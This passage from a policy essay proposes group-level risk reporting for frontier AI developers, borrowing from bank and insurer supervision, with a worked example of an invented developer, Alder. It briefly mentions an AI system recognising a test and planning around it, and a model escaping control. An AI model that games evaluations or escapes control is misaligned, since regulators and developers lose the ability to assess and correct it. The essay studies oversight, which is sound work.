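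The reports would cover how far AI is automating the developer's own research, including the share of computing that AI systems use to work autonomously and the share of their output that people check. ARI gives this subject its own reports because automation could make every other risk grow faster than the rules can adapt. The blueprint has no questions about parents, affiliates or debts. ARI has adopted the timing of listed companies' quarterly financial reports, but not their coverage of consolidated subsidiaries and what those subsidiaries owe.

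Mehta proposes "macro-prudential" governance, which means watching a whole industry for risks that build up across companies. A central office would collect reports from developers and look for links between them, such as shared cloud suppliers and base models, or staff who move between companies. It might notice, for example, that the same trick defeated safeguards at two companies. Many of these links do not depend on ownership, so this approach could pick up Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX's data centres. But it would not reveal who controls a developer or whether its parent is in trouble.

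Supervision could also start without a law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers sign contracts giving an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, so that no developer could cut off the money. A precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that inspected its members, and could suspend or expel them, before the United States had a central bank. Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the proposal.

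As an earlier step, each developer would publish a "governance map" showing who holds important powers and who can override them. The map should include any parent company that can overrule the developer's safety team, which makes it a simple way to learn who controls the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers and cloud companies to make supervision a condition of doing business. Having the parent sign the contract would also help, since it could otherwise move the researchers to a subsidiary that the contract doesn't bind.

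Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, proposes breaking up some groups instead of asking them for reports. Her National AI Charter Act, which she has published in outline but not introduced, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. It would also ban cross-shareholdings and interlocking boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Google would presumably have to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, and Amazon might have to sell its shares in Anthropic.

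This would make ownership much easier to understand, but Anthropic would still depend on rented computing because the contracts would remain. The outline does not define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell exactly which groups would have to separate.

### A group risk report for an invented developer

None of these plans includes a form that covers a developer's whole group, but existing financial forms contain many of the necessary questions. Suppose that Alder Holdings owns all of Alder Apps, a software company, and 85% of Alder AI, which trains models. Alder AI's other relationships are more complicated:

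- Cedar Cloud, an outside company, owns the remaining 15% of Alder AI, without votes. It also supplies most of Alder AI's computing for $250 million a month, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.
- Juniper Data Centre, an SPV, supplies the rest for $50 million a month. Outside investors own 80% of it and Alder AI owns 20%. Alder AI has promised to pay up to $4 billion if it leaves early.
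- Alder AI has $1.5 billion in cash. It has also lent $2.5 billion to Alder Holdings, which must repay $3 billion to its own lenders in June.

Neither Cedar nor Juniper is an affiliate of Alder AI, so a report limited to affiliates would omit all of the developer's computing. The form below also covers companies that Alder AI depends on, as a prospectus would.

| Question | Financial model | Alder's answer | Risk it could reveal |
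|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies belong to the group? | Form B for insurers, Form 17-H for brokers | Alder Holdings, Alder AI and Alder Apps | Work or models moving to an unregulated company |
| Who owns the developer? | Form FR Y-6 for bank holding companies | Alder Holdings 85%, Cedar 15% | Owners pressing for an early release |
| What have members of the group lent or guaranteed? | Form B | $2.5 billion from Alder AI to Alder Holdings | The parent draining money needed for testing |
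| What large dealings do they plan? | Form D for insurers | Another $500 million loan to Alder Holdings in May | The same drain, before it happens |
| What must the parent repay within a year? | Form 17-H | $3 billion in June | Financial trouble at the parent |
| What could the developer lose on vehicles outside its accounts? | The note on variable interest entities | Up to $4 billion on leaving Juniper, plus its investment and rent | The cost of using less computing |
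| Which suppliers could it not replace quickly? | A prospectus, or a European bank's register of technology contracts | Cedar | A sudden loss of computing |
| Which companies hold copies of the weights? | **None** | Alder AI and Alder Apps, with further copies on Cedar's servers | Theft, or use without safeguards |
| Who can switch off the computers or enter the building? | **None** | Cedar at its own sites, and Juniper's lenders ten days after a missed payment | A supplier or lender gaining control of computing or weights |
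| Who can overrule a decision to delay a model? | **None** | The chief executive of Alder Holdings | The parent forcing a release |
| How much computing did each company use to train each model? | **None** | Alder AI 8 × 10^25 operations, Alder Apps 4 × 10^25 | A group splitting a training run to stay below a threshold |
| Who uses models that are not yet public? | **None** | Alder Apps, for its own programming | Dangerous internal use |

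The financial answers are more useful together. Alder AI spends $400 million a month and takes in $200 million, so it draws $200 million a month from its reserves. Its own accounts show $4 billion in cash and loans, enough for 20 months. If Alder Holdings cannot repay its loan, Alder AI has only $1.5 billion, enough for seven and a half months. The loan planned for May would reduce that to five months.

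Suppose that Alder AI's next model would bring in another $150 million a month. Releasing it would cut the monthly shortfall to $50 million, and the $1.5 billion would last two and a half years. This gives the group a powerful reason not to delay the model, and the parent's chief executive can overrule anyone who wants to delay it. These answers give a supervisor good reason to look at Alder's tests before the release, though they don't show that Alder will neglect them.

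Alder Holdings should file the report, because Alder AI may not know about its parent's debts. Insurance law requires the top company in a group to file the enterprise risk report for the same reason. Quarterly reports would be frequent enough for most of the questions, but not for transfers of model weights, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy once another company has them. The supervisor would need notice before a transfer, as an insurance commissioner gets before a large loan to an affiliate.

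### Why AI hazards are harder to add up than debts

The hypothetical Alder Bank had lent $30 million to its trading affiliate and guaranteed $60 million of another affiliate's debt. A supervisor could add these amounts and compare the $90 million total with the bank's $100 million of capital. Nobody can do the same with the risk from a copy of the weights at Alder Apps and the risk from a weak test at Alder AI, or say how much "capital" would absorb the harm.

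Mehta tries to supply a unit. "Effective compute-at-risk" is meant to estimate how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A and R are scores from 0 to 1. A measures how autonomously the model can act relative to the most autonomous models in the industry, and R measures how many people and systems it reaches relative to the most widely used models.

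Suppose that Alder AI's model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and that a supervisor scores its autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.1. Multiplying the three numbers gives 6 × 10^24. If Alder Apps then builds the model into software with millions of users and the model's reach score rises to 0.5, the product is 3 × 10^25, five times as high, although Alder AI has not changed the model. A supervisor could not calculate the figure correctly without knowing what Alder Apps was doing.

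The calculation is simple, but the scores are matters of judgement. A company that persuaded its supervisor to lower the autonomy score from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve the result without reducing the risk. Banks have similarly chosen favourable assumptions when calculating the riskiness of their assets. Under international rules, the result of a bank's own calculation must now be at least 72.5% of the figure produced by a standard method. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables for AI, with developers disclosing both their own result and the standard one.

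Mehta also acknowledges differences that better scoring would not remove. Accounting has built-in checks. Alder AI's loan to its parent should appear as an asset in Alder AI's books and a debt in the parent's, but copying a model leaves no matching entry. Lenders and shareholders constantly reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for the danger from an AI model. An AI model's capabilities can change within weeks, while banking cycles take years. When AIG ran out of cash, the Federal Reserve could lend it $85 billion, but no authority could reverse the spread of a model that had escaped control.

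Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a capable AI system may recognise a test and plan around it. A bank's loans cannot do this, although companies have long tried to look good for inspectors.

These problems weaken the case for scoring risk more than the case for asking questions about it. A supervisor does not need a unit of risk to ask who holds the weights, and insurers' enterprise risk reports don't have to put a figure on each risk. Without a unit, however, supervisors can't adopt one of banking's best protections, the cap on loans to affiliates as a percentage of capital. The closest substitute would be a flat rule, such as a ban on giving an affiliate unreleased weights without the supervisor's approval.

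### Capture, leaks, cost and false assurance

Supervisors who work closely with a company for years may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Wills accepts that this danger is greater when companies can pay far more than the government, but thinks careful design can control it. Bank regulators, for example, rotate staff between companies and make them wait before taking a job at one. ARI's plan allows private firms to take over some inspections eventually, and would pay them through a government-run fund so that they depend less on the developers they inspect.

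Thomas's earlier outline, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, defends an industry body by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least give outsiders a defined role. This is a fair point about the present, but the body would also give developers votes. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, so there would be few smaller members to balance the largest.

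Mehta raises the opposite concern, that a government might use safety reports to coerce developers or punish those it dislikes. A list of a developer's debts and indispensable suppliers would help it do so. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the information and an expiry date for the system, which would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

Such a report would also attract spies and competitors. ARI would keep its filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Mehta would leave weights and users' data out of the reports. Both precautions are sensible, but a report showing where every copy of the weights is kept would still help a thief. Alder could file only the names of the companies that hold copies and let supervisors view the record of exact locations on its premises.

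The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. If the regulator assigned each of five developers a team the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014, it would need 75 to 100 people. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Even if everyone on the teams earned that much, the total would be at most $100 million a year, less than Anthropic alone took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. The paperwork could be a burden for smaller developers, which is a good reason to keep the form short and the threshold high.

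Governments may still struggle to hire the engineers. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some of them despite lower salaries. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million, and sees higher pay as an advantage of an industry-funded body. Reviewing the group report would take fewer engineers, because bank examiners and insurance analysts already know how to trace a loan or read an ownership chart. They would need engineers mainly for the questions about weights, training and computing.

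False assurance is a more serious problem. Insurers' parent companies often wrote "None" on their enterprise risk reports, and a regulator that receives many such answers may think it is better informed than it is. Mehta concedes that AI scores could look as rigorous as financial ratios without the conditions that make those ratios work, and would use trial exercises to find out whether the scores mean anything. That is reasonable for a pilot, but once a law relied on a score, officials might stop treating it as provisional.

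Good information can also mislead people if it makes them assume that someone will act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after the Swiss regulator had raised concerns for years without using its strongest power. They would not accept a company's claim that someone can stop a dangerous action unless that person has done so or has practised it in front of an independent observer. At Alder, a supervisor could ask the developer to withdraw the model from Alder Apps as an exercise, and time how long it takes to find and delete every copy.

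### Whether reports on models are enough

Some people would regulate the models and leave the corporate group alone. They argue that a regulator can test directly whether a model helps with biological weapons, whereas Alder Holdings' debts are at most weak, indirect evidence of danger. If a parent's financial trouble makes a model more dangerous, that should be detectable in the model or in how the developer guards it, and a regulator can examine both. Model reports also avoid months of argument about which companies are affiliates.

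Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that it is becoming hard to say what counts as a model. Developers adjust, combine and extend existing models, so a duty to report each "new model" would either catch trivial changes or miss important ones. Many small models working together may be more dangerous than one large one. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would also discourage developers from looking for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each company report regularly on any dangerous ability it has found in anything it trains, stores or uses, and file a further report when it makes a major decision.

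These arguments favour looking at the whole developer, but they don't show that a regulator should also look at its parent. The case for that depends on changes that a report about a model could miss. For example, a description of Alder AI's latest model would stay the same if Alder Apps received a copy of the model, or if the parent halved the budget for testing the next one.

There is no public case of a parent company's money troubles weakening a developer's safety tests, so it is uncertain how much this matters. The evidence so far supports a short group report better than full supervision of every company in the group. A regulator could start by adding two questions to model reports, asking which companies hold the weights and which use the model before its release. It could then ask for financial details only where the answers gave it a reason to.
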